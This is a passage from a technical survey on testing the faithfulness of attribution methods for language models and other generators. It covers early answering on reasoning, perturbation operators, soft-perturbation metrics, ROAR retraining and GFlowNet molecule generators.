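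For o4-mini, one sentence was enough to reproduce the answer in only 1.6% of cases, and removing one changed the answer in 88.3%. Basu and Chakraborty interpret this as genuine step-by-step reasoning. But with only two possible answers, random guessing would match the original about half the time. The 1.6% figure suggests that most outputs contained no usable answer, which the test then counted as a change. Testers should record missing answers separately from changed ones, as they should for outputs that reach the length limit.

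### Steps whose use comes later

Bogdan and colleagues found with the base-16 number that forcing an early answer can make a useful step look unimportant if the model hasn't acted on it yet. The table illustrates this with invented probabilities of the answer "70" when the tester forces an answer and when the tester lets the model finish its reasoning.

| Last step kept | Forced to answer | Allowed to continue |
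|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| "The text should give the date" | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| "It opened in 1931" | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| "2001 minus 1931 is 70" | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The plan to look for the date does not make the model more likely to answer "70" when it is forced to answer immediately, but it raises the probability that the model eventually reaches "70" from 0.50 to 0.88. The text up to that point is therefore sufficient for the model to reach the answer if it continues generating, but not if it must answer at once.

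The prompt that forces an answer may itself cause problems, because it interrupts the model where it would not normally stop. Boppana and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. In smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, but the forced answers did not. The researchers suggest the unnatural prompt may be why. But a probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer, not that the model could already use it to answer.

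Results from truncated reasoning should therefore be interpreted cautiously. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models forced to answer after a quarter of their reasoning still solved nearly half of the problems they had originally solved. The paper concludes that the essential information accumulates early and that later steps contribute little. But the models failed on more than half of those problems, and some of the ones they still solved may have needed no reasoning. Keeping three quarters of the reasoning barely reduced accuracy, which is better evidence that the last quarter was unnecessary.

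Lanham and colleagues also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and had the model continue from there before answering. The area over the curve was larger than for early answering on all eight tasks, for example 0.52 instead of 0.44 on AQuA. Early answering may have understated how much the model relied on its reasoning, but a mistake can also mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no reasoning. To separate these explanations, a tester can cut the reasoning at the same points without adding a mistake, then compare the answers the model gives when forced to answer immediately with those it reaches when it continues.

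## How much does the result depend on how the input is perturbed?

Every test so far removes part of the input. The tester can delete words, replace them with a placeholder or other words, or hide them from the model's attention. The method used is called the perturbation operator, and the choice of operator can determine whether an attribution looks faithful.

### Why damaged prompts are a bigger problem for generators

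A prompt with words missing may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text in the model's training data. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) argue in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* that this matters more for models that predict the next token. Their training text rarely has gaps, whereas models such as BERT learn by filling gaps.

A generator also has more ways to react. The film classifier must choose between "positive" and "negative" whatever it receives. A language model given a prompt with missing words can point out the gap, ask what the user meant or continue in the style of a garbled document. These possible responses take probability away from the original answer, even if the missing words were irrelevant.

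The table shows invented probabilities that a model answers "70" when asked how old the bridge was in 2001. The tester perturbs either the year or the bridge's length.

| Operator | Date sentence | "70" | Length sentence | "70" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | The bridge opened in 1931 | 0.90 | It is 310 metres long | 0.90 |
| deletion | The bridge opened in | 0.10 | It is metres long | 0.84 |
| placeholder | The bridge opened in XXX | 0.05 | It is XXX metres long | 0.60 |
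| replacement | The bridge opened in 1920 | 0.02 | It is 200 metres long | 0.90 |

With the placeholder, the model often comments on the gap instead of giving an age, so the length seems to matter for a question about age. Replacement avoids this false effect, but when applied to the date, it tests how the model responds to a wrong year instead of a missing one. The model confidently calculates 81 from the wrong year.

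### How often each operator produces unusual text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often removing tokens from short film reviews made them out-of-distribution for two versions of the small language model Gemma-2b, an off-the-shelf model that follows instructions and one trained further on the review task. They removed between 10% and 50% of the tokens, in order of attribution, and counted a text as out-of-distribution if the model found it less probable than 99% of the original reviews. By this definition, about 1% of unaltered reviews would also be out-of-distribution. The table gives the percentage of out-of-distribution texts for the off-the-shelf model and three attribution methods. Gradient norm uses the size of the gradient at each token, erasure blanks one token at a time, and KernelSHAP fits a linear model to random perturbations.

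| Operator | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9 | 32.8 | 81.4 |
| Placeholder for an unknown word | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.8 |
| Placeholder for a masked word | 94.8 | 93.3 | 98.5 |
| Hiding tokens from attention | 80.9 | 62.6 | 74.1 |
| Rewriting by Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Rewriting by GPT-J-6B | 8.3 | 10.9 | 6.4 |

How much deletion damages the text depends on which tokens the attribution ranks highly. Deleting KernelSHAP's top tokens produced unusual text four times as often as deleting gradient norm's. A tester who compares two attributions with the same operator therefore can't assume that the damage affects both equally and cancels out.

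For the model with further training, none of these percentages exceeded 2.3. Such training can make a model worse at recognising odd text, so low percentages alone don't prove that the damage was harmless. But for this model, the operators also produced largely similar rankings of the attribution methods. For the off-the-shelf model, only the rewriting operators produced closely similar rankings. Most people who test generators use off-the-shelf models, for which the choice of operator matters most.

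### Hiding tokens during generation

In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) hide tokens by changing the model's attention mask, which controls which tokens each position can read. The prompt is unchanged, so every token keeps its place, but no position can attend to a hidden token while the model generates its answer.

The symmetric relevance gain is the difference between two runs of the test on the same attribution, one that hides the most important tokens first and one that hides the least important first. Both runs hide the same number of tokens, so taking the difference should cancel some of the damage that hiding causes by itself.

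They tested Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions about short passages, using ROUGE-L to measure how similar the answers were to the original ones. Their own attribution method, MACS, picks out tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. Its gain was 0.315, close to the 0.323 of the gradient-based AttnLRP. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, gained only 0.082, and random orders gained about zero. The results for AttnLRP and rollout count against the idea that this operator favours attributions built from attention.

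Hiding tokens may still produce out-of-distribution inputs. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that a similar operator, which left the text intact, did so in 63% to 81% of cases.

### Filling the gap with another model's words

In Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, replacement is part of the attribution method itself. To explain a token, ReAGent repeats three steps:

1. Replace a random 30% of the preceding tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill gaps.
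2. If the target token becomes less probable, raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower the others.
3. Stop when the target stays among the model's top three predictions after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

When Zhao and Shan used random words as replacements, the method took an average of 3,126 to 4,878 steps, depending on the model, compared with 108 to 364 with RoBERTa's words. But attributions from random words scored higher on Soft-NC, a metric explained below, for all six models. Results on its companion metric, Soft-NS, were mixed. Fluent replacements made the method much faster, but there is little evidence that they made its attributions more faithful.

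A fluent replacement can also restore what the tester meant to remove. If a caption elsewhere in the prompt gives the year 1931, RoBERTa may well write "1931" again.

### Counterfactual rewriting

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead have an editor model write replacements that should change the prediction. They train the editor on texts with 5% to 50% of the tokens masked, together with each text's label, so that it learns to restore a text that fits the label. The test then has four steps:

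1. Choose a foil, the label that the tested model considers second most likely.
2. Mask the 10% of tokens that did most to make the model prefer its prediction to the foil, according to the attribution.
3. Give the editor the masked text and the foil, and run the tested model on the editor's new text.
4. If the prediction has not changed, mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

An attribution does well if masking a small share of tokens flips the prediction. On short film reviews, with the smallest editor and the Gemma model trained for the task, the average share masked was 33.5% for gradient norm and 44.6% for random scores. Texts that never flipped counted as 50%. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients were at most slightly better than random scores. For the off-the-shelf model, gradient norm had a smaller advantage, with 41.4% against 44.8%, and on news articles no method consistently beat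 random scores.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the tested model. A position can also score well in this test because a new word there could change the prediction, even if the old word contributed nothing. For example, if the tester masks "film" in "a film about trains", the editor can write "a dreadful mess about trains". The prediction becomes negative, although "film" may have had no influence on the original prediction.

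The experiments cover only classification. For a generator, the tester would have to choose a foil outcome, such as "88" for the bridge's age, and the editor could then change 1931 to 1913. An open-ended answer may have no obvious foil.

### Soft perturbation

In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) take another approach to the same problem. They object that complete removal produces unnatural inputs and ignores the sizes of the scores.

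Their soft perturbation removes part of every word. The model represents each token as a vector of numbers, called an embedding. For a token with embedding xᵢ and attribution aᵢ between 0 and 1, the perturbed embedding is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ ⊙ eᵢ

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors element by element, and each element of eᵢ is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The sufficiency test uses q = aᵢ, and the comprehensiveness test uses q = 1 − aᵢ. A token with a score of 0.8 therefore keeps about 80% of its elements in the sufficiency test and 20% in the comprehensiveness test.

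Let D be the drop in the probability of the predicted class, counting increases as zero, and let D₀ be the drop when every embedding is zero. The two metrics, normalised soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency, then simplify to

Soft-NC = D(important parts removed) / D₀

Soft-NS = (D₀ − D(important parts kept)) / D₀

Higher is better for both. Zhao and Aletras checked the metrics by counting how often each one rated a real attribution above random scores. On four text-classification tasks with BERT-type models, Soft-NC did so in 52.9% of comparisons and the version with complete removal in 39.4%. The figures for sufficiency were 46.2% and 34.9%. The soft versions did better, but a coin toss would favor the real attribution half the time. Ties may explain some of the low figures, since they count against a metric.

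### Soft perturbation for generated text

Zhao and Shan adapted the metrics to language models to evaluate ReAGent. They first treated the next token as the predicted class, but its probability proved too sensitive to perturbation. Because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, a perturbation often reduced the original token's probability to almost zero. D was then close to the token's original probability, whichever words the attribution had selected.

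They therefore redefined D as the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions over the whole vocabulary. This distance still registers a change when the original token has become very unlikely, but it also counts shifts among tokens the model did not write. They set negative values of Soft-NS to zero and, for longer outputs, averaged the scores calculated at every fifth token.

ReAGent was compared with seven other methods on six models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The tasks were predicting a word related to an earlier one, answering questions about short stories and continuing biographies. When the results were averaged by task and by model, ReAGent came first in 17 of 18 comparisons.

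### Attributions that keep more of the input

In soft perturbation, an attribution determines how much of the input the tester keeps, as well as which parts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, first released in January 2026, identifies this as a bias. With m tokens and scores sᵢ, the expected share of the input that the sufficiency test keeps is the average score:

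π̂ = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ

High scores also make the comprehensiveness test remove more of the input, so an attribution can improve on both metrics just by giving every word a higher score.

Suppose a prompt's four words account for 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the effect of blanking the whole prompt, and that their effects are additive. Soft-NC and Soft-NS then have the same expected value, which is the sum of each word's score times its share of the effect.

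| Attribution | Scores | Words kept on average | Original metric | Metric with half the words kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.81, 0.36, 0.09, 0.04 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Uniform | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

B's scores are the squares of A's, so both rank the words identically, yet A does better on the original metric. The uniform attribution, which gives every word the same score, does better than both.

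The proposed remedy raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

The tester then computes Soft-NC and Soft-NS from the new scores. For π = 0.5, α is 1 for A, 0.5 for B and about 3.1 for the uniform attribution, which gives the last column of the table. The researchers repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average 15 random perturbations at each value, and report the area under the curve. They call the new metrics π-Soft-NC and π-Soft-NS.

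The correction changed the ranking considerably. The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. Grad-ELLM, the researchers' own attribution method, combines gradients with attention. Value zeroing blanks one token's internal representation at a time and measures the effect.

| Attribution | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS | Area for π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
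| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

Random scores ranked second out of eight on the original metric but last on the corrected one, where attention ranked first. The bias might also explain an example that Zhao and Aletras present as a success of soft perturbation. On one news article, Integrated Gradients and random scores did about equally well with complete removal (0.186 and 0.194), but Integrated Gradients had a Soft-NC of 0.997 and random scores had 0.003. Integrated Gradients also had a much higher Soft-NS, as one would expect if its importance scores were higher on average.

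ReAGent lost its lead under the corrected metrics. Averaged over five data sets, its π-Soft-NC on Llama was 0.761, below the 0.779 for random scores. It also had the lowest π-Soft-NS of any non-random attribution method on both Llama and Mistral-7B. The change in metrics may not fully explain these results, because the models were also different and the researchers limited ReAGent to 32 steps to save computation.

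Grad-ELLM had the highest average π-Soft-NC on both models. But on Llama that lead comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, and Grad-ELLM ranks fourth on average across the other four data sets. The researchers chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers separately for each data set and model, using the same metrics.

Llama's scores on BoolQ ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4, so partly blanked prompts moved the output further from the original than completely blank ones did. This could happen because the remaining words supported the opposite answer, or because the damage itself affected the output. The researchers acknowledge that equalising the amount kept does not make the inputs natural. Their formula blanks each token completely or not at all, whereas Zhao and Aletras blank some elements of each embedding. The formula's perturbation is therefore soft only on average over many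 draws.

Most attributions beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. The researchers can't tell whether the models needed more context than remains when π is small or whether the attributions ranked the top words badly.

### Comparing attributions with random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, control the amount kept by comparing each attribution with random sets of equally many tokens. They keep the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, apply an operator to the rest and measure retention, which is the model's score for its original prediction, rescaled so that an empty input gives 0 and the full input gives 1. They repeat this for 50 random sets. The win rate is the share of these sets that the attribution beats, and it should be about 50% for an uninformative attribution.

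They use two operators. Deletion removes the tokens that the attribution did not select, while retrieval infill replaces them with tokens from other texts in the data set, leaving out words that indicate a label. In their example, a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" at 0.78 and an empty text at 0.50, and the attribution selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deletion leaves "gorgeous seductive", which scores 0.72, with a retention of 0.79 and a win rate of 92%. Infill produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which scores 0.61, with a retention of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%. Infill keeps the length of the text, but the result doesn't read like natural English.

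The main experiments covered seven language models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and four classification tasks. The table shows some of the win rates for attention.

| Model and task | Deletion | Infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, whether one sentence implies another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, the same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-2, short film reviews | 60.6% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
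| Llama-3.1-8B, long film reviews | 52.5% | 75.3% |

In the first row, which attribution method looks better also depends on the operator. Gradients had a win rate of about 83% with either operator. Attention had a slightly higher win rate than gradients with deletion and a far lower one with infill.

The gap of 44 percentage points is unusually large. Across the 28 combinations of model and task, the median gap for attention was about 3 points, and only four gaps exceeded 10. Switching operators moved five of the 28 combinations across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence.

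Whether deletion or infill gives the higher win rate seems to depend on the length of the text. Deletion gave the higher rate in 14 of 21 comparisons on shorter texts, while infill did so for four of the seven models on long reviews. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, whereas infill keeps its length. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the models split only four to three on long reviews.

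Placeholders did much worse than deletion. For GPT-2 on short reviews, the win rate for attention was 59.8% with deletion and about 13% with either of two placeholders. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the difference to degenerate outputs and don't use placeholders for language models.

Comparison with the random sets also showed that some attributions did worse than chance. With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. Some of these rates were so close to 50% that the difference could be due to chance, but in several examples gradients gave the highest score to the word "a" and ignored the adjectives.

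Basu and Chakraborty also compared raw scores with win rates in 120 tests of reasoning steps. The two disagreed in 53, and in 49 of those only the raw score was favourable. For Llama-70B on one set of questions, removing the selected steps gave a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the win rate was only 19%, because removing random steps usually did as much damage.

The size of the removed units also matters. In a small test on 50 mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a necessity win rate of 13% for single tokens and 80% for whole reasoning steps. The wording of the instruction can affect the result too, even though the tester doesn't perturb that part of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short reviews, the win rate for attention ranged from 43% to 73% across five wordings.

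### What a result under one operator supports

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a statistical method for experiments on models' internal workings, treats a reported score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. Applied to deletion tests, this means that

faithfulness score = average of score(x, x′), with x drawn from the prompts and x′ from the operator's perturbations of x

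Changing the perturbation operator changes the distribution of x′, and therefore the quantity the tester estimates. More samples make the estimate for deletion more precise, but they don't bring it closer to the value for infill.

If deleting the three highest-ranked sentences changes the answer more often than deleting three random ones, the ranking predicts which deletions matter for these prompts. This doesn't show that the model relies on the facts in those sentences, because deleting them may also disrupt the text more than deleting random ones would.

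That explanation is less likely when operators that damage the text in different ways agree. Basu and Chakraborty recommend treating two conflicting results as bounds, but the true degree of reliance may not lie between them, since both operators could overstate it. Their evidence that agreement indicates faithfulness is also partly circular, because they identify the faithful examples by their high win rates.

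These experiments mostly measure a class label or a next-token distribution. For longer generated answers, the tester should count responses that comment on missing text or ask for clarification as a separate outcome, as with unfinished answers. If such responses become common after the tester damages an irrelevant sentence, the perturbation operator is unsuitable for that model.

To estimate the average effect of random removal, a tester can generate one output from each random set under each operator. With 50 random sets and two operators, this baseline takes 100 outputs for one prompt. Win rates take 5,000 if the tester generates 50 new outputs per set under each operator.

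## Can the retraining test be applied to a generator?

The retraining test, ROAR, deals with unnatural inputs by training a new model on them. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have applied it to a decoder-only language model, the standard kind that generates text from left to right. The test would take a lot of compute, and the tester would first have to decide which tokens to erase, what to train the new model on and how to score it. Training one model to accept missing inputs takes less compute.

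### What ROAR found on classifiers

Hooker and colleagues checked their procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the class. They removed features using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so this ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

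On photographs, the basic gradient methods did no better than random choice or a filter that marks the edges in an image. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute attributions for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those attributions, while VarGrad takes their variance. Averaging the attributions without squaring them did not help.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on negative attributions. Suppose wheels are stronger evidence for "lorry" than for "car", so they get a high score in photographs of lorries and a negative one in photographs of cars. ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts of each image first, which erases the wheels from the lorries and leaves them on the cars. The retrained model can then recognise a car by its wheels, and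 its high accuracy makes the attribution look bad.

This fits the earlier results, because squares and variances are never negative. The basic attributions performed worse than random choice, but slightly better than it when Hooker and colleagues squared them without averaging. The sign therefore seems to explain part of the difference, but not the much larger lead of the two methods that combine 15 attributions.

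Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them. With this change, Integrated Gradients beat the two other gradient methods they tried on three small image data sets. They count this in favour of their test because theory predicts that Integrated Gradients should do best, but a test chosen because its results match a theory is weak evidence for that theory. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels and found that it barely separated the methods.

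### Recursive ROAR

In the film review, a retrained classifier can switch to "warm" once "funny" is removed, so accuracy may not fall even if the attribution is right. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) therefore recomputes the attributions after each round of retraining. "Warm" should then rank first and be removed next. On the artificial data, this recursive version matched the result for the true ranking exactly.

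They summarise each curve by comparing it with the curve for random removal:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the attribution's curve) / (area between the random curve and the accuracy with everything masked)

A value of 0% means no better than random, and 100% means that the first removal destroys all useful information. The table shows some results for an older recurrent network (LSTM) and for RoBERTa.

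| Data set | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3% | 33% | 25% | 35% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 19% | −14% | 51% | 57% |
| Artificial stories with questions (bAbI-3) | 73% | 26% | 34% | −28% |

Neither method is better everywhere, so a result for one model and task says little about another.

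Even with recursion, the pattern of masked words can still reveal the label. If the tester masks "bad" in negative reviews because it explains their label, any "bad" that remains probably belongs to a positive review. Recursion also takes the test further from the original model, since every attribution after the first round explains a retrained model. Madsen and colleagues accept that their results describe an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

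### What a tester would have to choose

A generator can be retrained on either human text or the original model's outputs. With human text, the test measures which inputs help predict what people wrote, including through patterns the original model never learned. Training on the original model's outputs keeps the test closer to the model that the attribution explains.

The simplest score is the new model's loss, meaning the negative log-probability it gives to held-out outputs. If the new model learned perfectly and the gaps gave nothing away, erasing part of the input would raise the average loss by

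extra loss = H(output | remaining input) − H(output | full input)

where H is the entropy, or average unpredictability, of the output. Suppose the answer is one of two equally likely years and the prompt states it twice. Erasing one mention costs nothing, and erasing both costs log 2 = 0.69 nats.

The choice of what is erased can reveal the answer in a generator too. Suppose every context contains the right date, such as 1931, and a misprint with the last two digits swapped, such as 1913. If the attribution always picks the date that the model used, the tester erases 1931 and leaves 1913. The new model can learn to swap the digits back, so the loss doesn't rise even though the original model depended on the erased date.

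The tester also has to choose whether to erase tokens from the prompt or from the prefix. In ordinary training, one run over a text trains the predictions for all its tokens, because later positions reuse what the model computed at earlier ones. One run is not enough if each output token has its own list of erased prefix tokens. Vafa and colleagues explain that information about an erased token could still reach a position through other positions where that token wasn't erased. Preventing this takes a separate run for each output token, or 200 runs for a 200-token text.

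### Erased prefix tokens can come back

Suppose a training text reads "The bridge opened in 1931. In 2001 it was 70 years old", and the attribution ranks "1931" as the most important token for "70". The tester hides "1931" when the new model learns to predict "70", but the model still learns to write "1931" at its original position. When it generates the text, it writes the date and can then read it when predicting the age, which it could never do in training. Its answer therefore shows neither how well it does without the date nor how well it would do if trained with it.

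Hiding the date again during generation is difficult, because the attribution explains the token "70" and the model hasn't written that token yet. The original model would have to predict the next token at every step and supply a new attribution for it. Erasing "1931" from the training text doesn't work either, because the retrained model would learn to write "The bridge opened in" followed by a gap. Its output would look worse whether or not the date mattered for the age.

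| Tokens erased | Scored on stored outputs | Scored on newly generated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the stored output may still contain the erased fact | training and use match as well as they normally do |
| Prefix | training and use match, but each token needs its own run | the new model can write the erased tokens again |

To find out which parts of a prompt lead to an answer, a tester should erase prompt tokens, train a new model on the original model's outputs, and score the answers it generates.

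Even this version would take a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered data sets and trained five models on each, or 2,700 in total. Sarpong and Commey observe that the computation required has limited retraining tests to small experiments, and recent evaluations such as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* test language models by perturbation without retraining them. Cai and colleagues reduced the computation by a factor of about 100 by starting from the explained model and training only its last layer, using 10% of the data and 10% of the usual number of passes over it. They have tried this only on image classifiers.

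### Training one model to accept missing inputs

A model that has seen random gaps in training can take every deletion test without further retraining. Vafa and colleagues did this for GPT-2 before searching for the short sets of words that suffice for a prediction. Their aim was to make the model's predictions from incomplete texts compatible with its predictions from complete ones. If the second word of a text is missing, for example, a compatible prediction of the third word averages over everything the second could have been:

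p(y₃ | y₁) = Σₖ p(y₃ | y₁, y₂ = k) × p(y₂ = k | y₁)

*Probabilistic Attribution* computes an average of this kind by trying every token in the vocabulary. A compatible model provides it in a single run.

The researchers tested the idea on an artificial language. Each text has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign and then whichever digit was more common. A model given only three of the digits, all of them 1, should predict a final 1 with probability 0.79, because the other 14 could make 0 more common. The predictions of a model with ordinary training did not reflect this uncertainty. A model trained with word dropout, which leaves out random words, came close to the correct probabilities and predicted complete texts as well as the ordinary model.

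GPT-2 Large was trained on complete texts half the time and on random subsets of their tokens otherwise. The number of tokens kept was varied, because choosing uniformly among all subsets of 1,024 tokens almost always keeps about half of them. The training took 15 hours on one processor and did not make the model worse at predicting complete texts.

The extra training changed the explanations. In the experiment with the traveller in Japan, the sufficient sets averaged 13.1 tokens for the original GPT-2 and 7.1 for the new model. This may be because the original model handled fragments badly, but the new one may also rely on different words. Since the extra training used web text, the new model learned what people write when some of the context is unknown. To reproduce the original model's behaviour on incomplete inputs, it would have to learn from that model's outputs.

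Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, propose avoiding the mismatch by using the tested model itself. When they fine-tune RoBERTa, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in the other half. On 16 classification data sets, this did not reduce accuracy on complete texts. In a statistical test of the model's internal activations, masked inputs consistently looked normal only after this training.

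Attribution methods that mask words and measure the effect were the most faithful on these models. The best one searches directly for the masking order that lowers performance most, so its lead is expected. Madsen and colleagues leave decoder-only models to future work, but expect the method to handle generated text if the tester replaces accuracy with a measure such as ROUGE. This expectation is too optimistic, because ROUGE also depends on output length.

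Unlike ROAR's masks, random masks also can't reveal the answer through their pattern during training. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, fine-tune a classifier once on randomly masked inputs and never remove a larger share of the input in the test than in training. To check the method, they mixed increasing amounts of noise into an attribution. A good test should rank the noisier versions lower. For Grad-CAM on a set of small photographs, ROAR ranked the versions in almost exactly the wrong order (a correlation of 0.99, where −1 is perfect), while F-Fidelity reached −0.60.

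This check assumes that the original attribution is better than noise. Hooker and colleagues' results cast doubt on that for some methods. For short film reviews, a deletion test without fine-tuning ranked the versions just as well, so the benefit of training with gaps may depend on the model and the type of data.

Steerling-8B comes closest to applying this idea to a large generator. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs trained this diffusion language model from the start to restore masked tokens, so a mask is a normal input for it. To score an input token, the developers replace it with a mask and measure how much the output token's logit drops. The model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The approach can't explain a model already trained without masks, and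 a logit can fall without any change in the token's probability.

### Retraining without some of the training examples

Researchers have carried out retraining tests on image generators, but by removing whole training examples instead of parts of each input. They used diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) defines the effect of training example i on an output x as

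Δᵢ(x) = V(x; model trained without example i) − V(x; model trained on everything)

where V is any score for the output. Retraining once for every example would take far too long, so experiments remove many examples together.

*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) applied the retraining test to 60 images from two data sets, one of which consists of photographs of faces. After generating each image, the researchers removed the 1,000 training images that an attribution method ranked as most influential, retrained the model from scratch, and generated the image again from the same random seed. They measured the change by the distance between pixels and by the similarity of CLIP embeddings, which represent the content of images.

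When the model was retrained without the examples the paper's method chose, the regenerated images were clearly distorted. Using the same seed works like shared-noise sampling, but retraining itself can change the image, so the researchers also removed 1,000 random examples to provide a noise floor. They also compared their method with one that picks the training images most similar to the output and one based on gradients.

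Other work removes whole groups of training examples. *GUDA* (2026) estimates how a generator would behave if it had never seen a particular class of object or artistic style. It treats a model retrained without that group as the correct answer and approximates that model by unlearning, which makes an existing model forget the group. *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) avoids both retraining and unlearning by using a generator whose components can be recombined to leave out a source. This gives exactly the same result as retraining without that source.

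Removing examples avoids some of ROAR's problems, because the remaining images have no gaps that could look unusual or give away an answer. Redundancy is still a problem, since a near-copy of a removed image may remain in the training data.

The two kinds of removal also test different things. If a language model gives the bridge's opening date, retraining it without an encyclopedia article about the bridge tests whether it learned the date from that article. Erasing the date from prompts tests whether it takes the date from the prompt. A model can give a memorised date when the prompt omits it, or copy the date from the prompt without having been trained on the article.

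## How do the tests apply to molecule generators, agents and diffusion models?

Molecule generators, agents and diffusion models also produce their outputs in steps, but they can't always be tested the same way as language models. A molecule generator may have no prompt to delete words from. An agent's actions change what it observes next, and an image diffusion model revises the whole image at every step instead of adding to it.

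### Several routes to one molecule

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object such as a molecule through a series of small additions. At each step, a network called the policy gives every permitted addition a probability, and the program samples one. Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, describe the aim of training, which is to make the probability of finishing with an object x proportional to its reward R:

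P(x) ∝ R(x)

A molecule with twice the reward of another should therefore appear twice as often. This suits drug discovery, where chemists usually want many different candidates rather than a single best one.

A language model writes its tokens in a fixed order, so each series of tokens has only one route. A GFlowNet can often reach the same molecule by several routes, and the molecule's probability is the sum over all of them:

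P(x) = Σ P(τ), over the routes τ that end in x

Suppose a policy always builds the same molecule. It attaches the ring first with probability 0.8 and the side chain first with probability 0.2, and a perturbation reverses these two numbers. The divergence between trajectories is

KL(P‖Q) = 0.8 × log(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.8) = 0.83 nats

The outcome does not change, because the policy still builds the same molecule every time. Re-scoring only the more common route would make the effect look even larger, at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A chemist who asks why the model proposes this molecule should ignore both figures. But the change of route could matter if the route is also a recipe for making the molecule in a laboratory.

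Most objects have too many routes to add up. A black-and-white image with D pixels, painted one pixel at a time in any order, has D! of them. Zhang and colleagues estimate the sum with a second policy that takes the finished object apart. They sample M routes backwards from x and compute

P(x) ≈ (1/M) Σ P(τ) / B(τ | x)

where B is the probability that the backward policy gives to the route. In the example, a backward policy that picks each route half the time gives ratios of 1.6 and 0.4 before the perturbation, and 0.4 and 1.6 after it. Both pairs average 1, which is the correct probability. Zhang and colleagues use this estimate to score models on test data, but a tester could also use it to re-score a molecule after a perturbation without tying the score to one route.

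### The SynFlowNet study

SynFlowNet is a GFlowNet that assembles molecules from purchasable starting materials using documented chemical reactions. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, November 2025, revised August 2026) examines a version trained to produce drug-like molecules. Its reward is QED, a score between 0 and 1 that standard chemistry software computes from a molecule's structure.

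They apply Integrated Gradients to the log-probability of the Stop action, which marks the molecule as complete. They chose this action because the whole molecule is present by then, and they acknowledge that it leaves out all earlier decisions. The attribution can therefore help explain why the policy stopped, but not why it chose a particular building block. They also sum absolute attribution values, so an atom that made stopping less likely counts as much as one that made it more likely.

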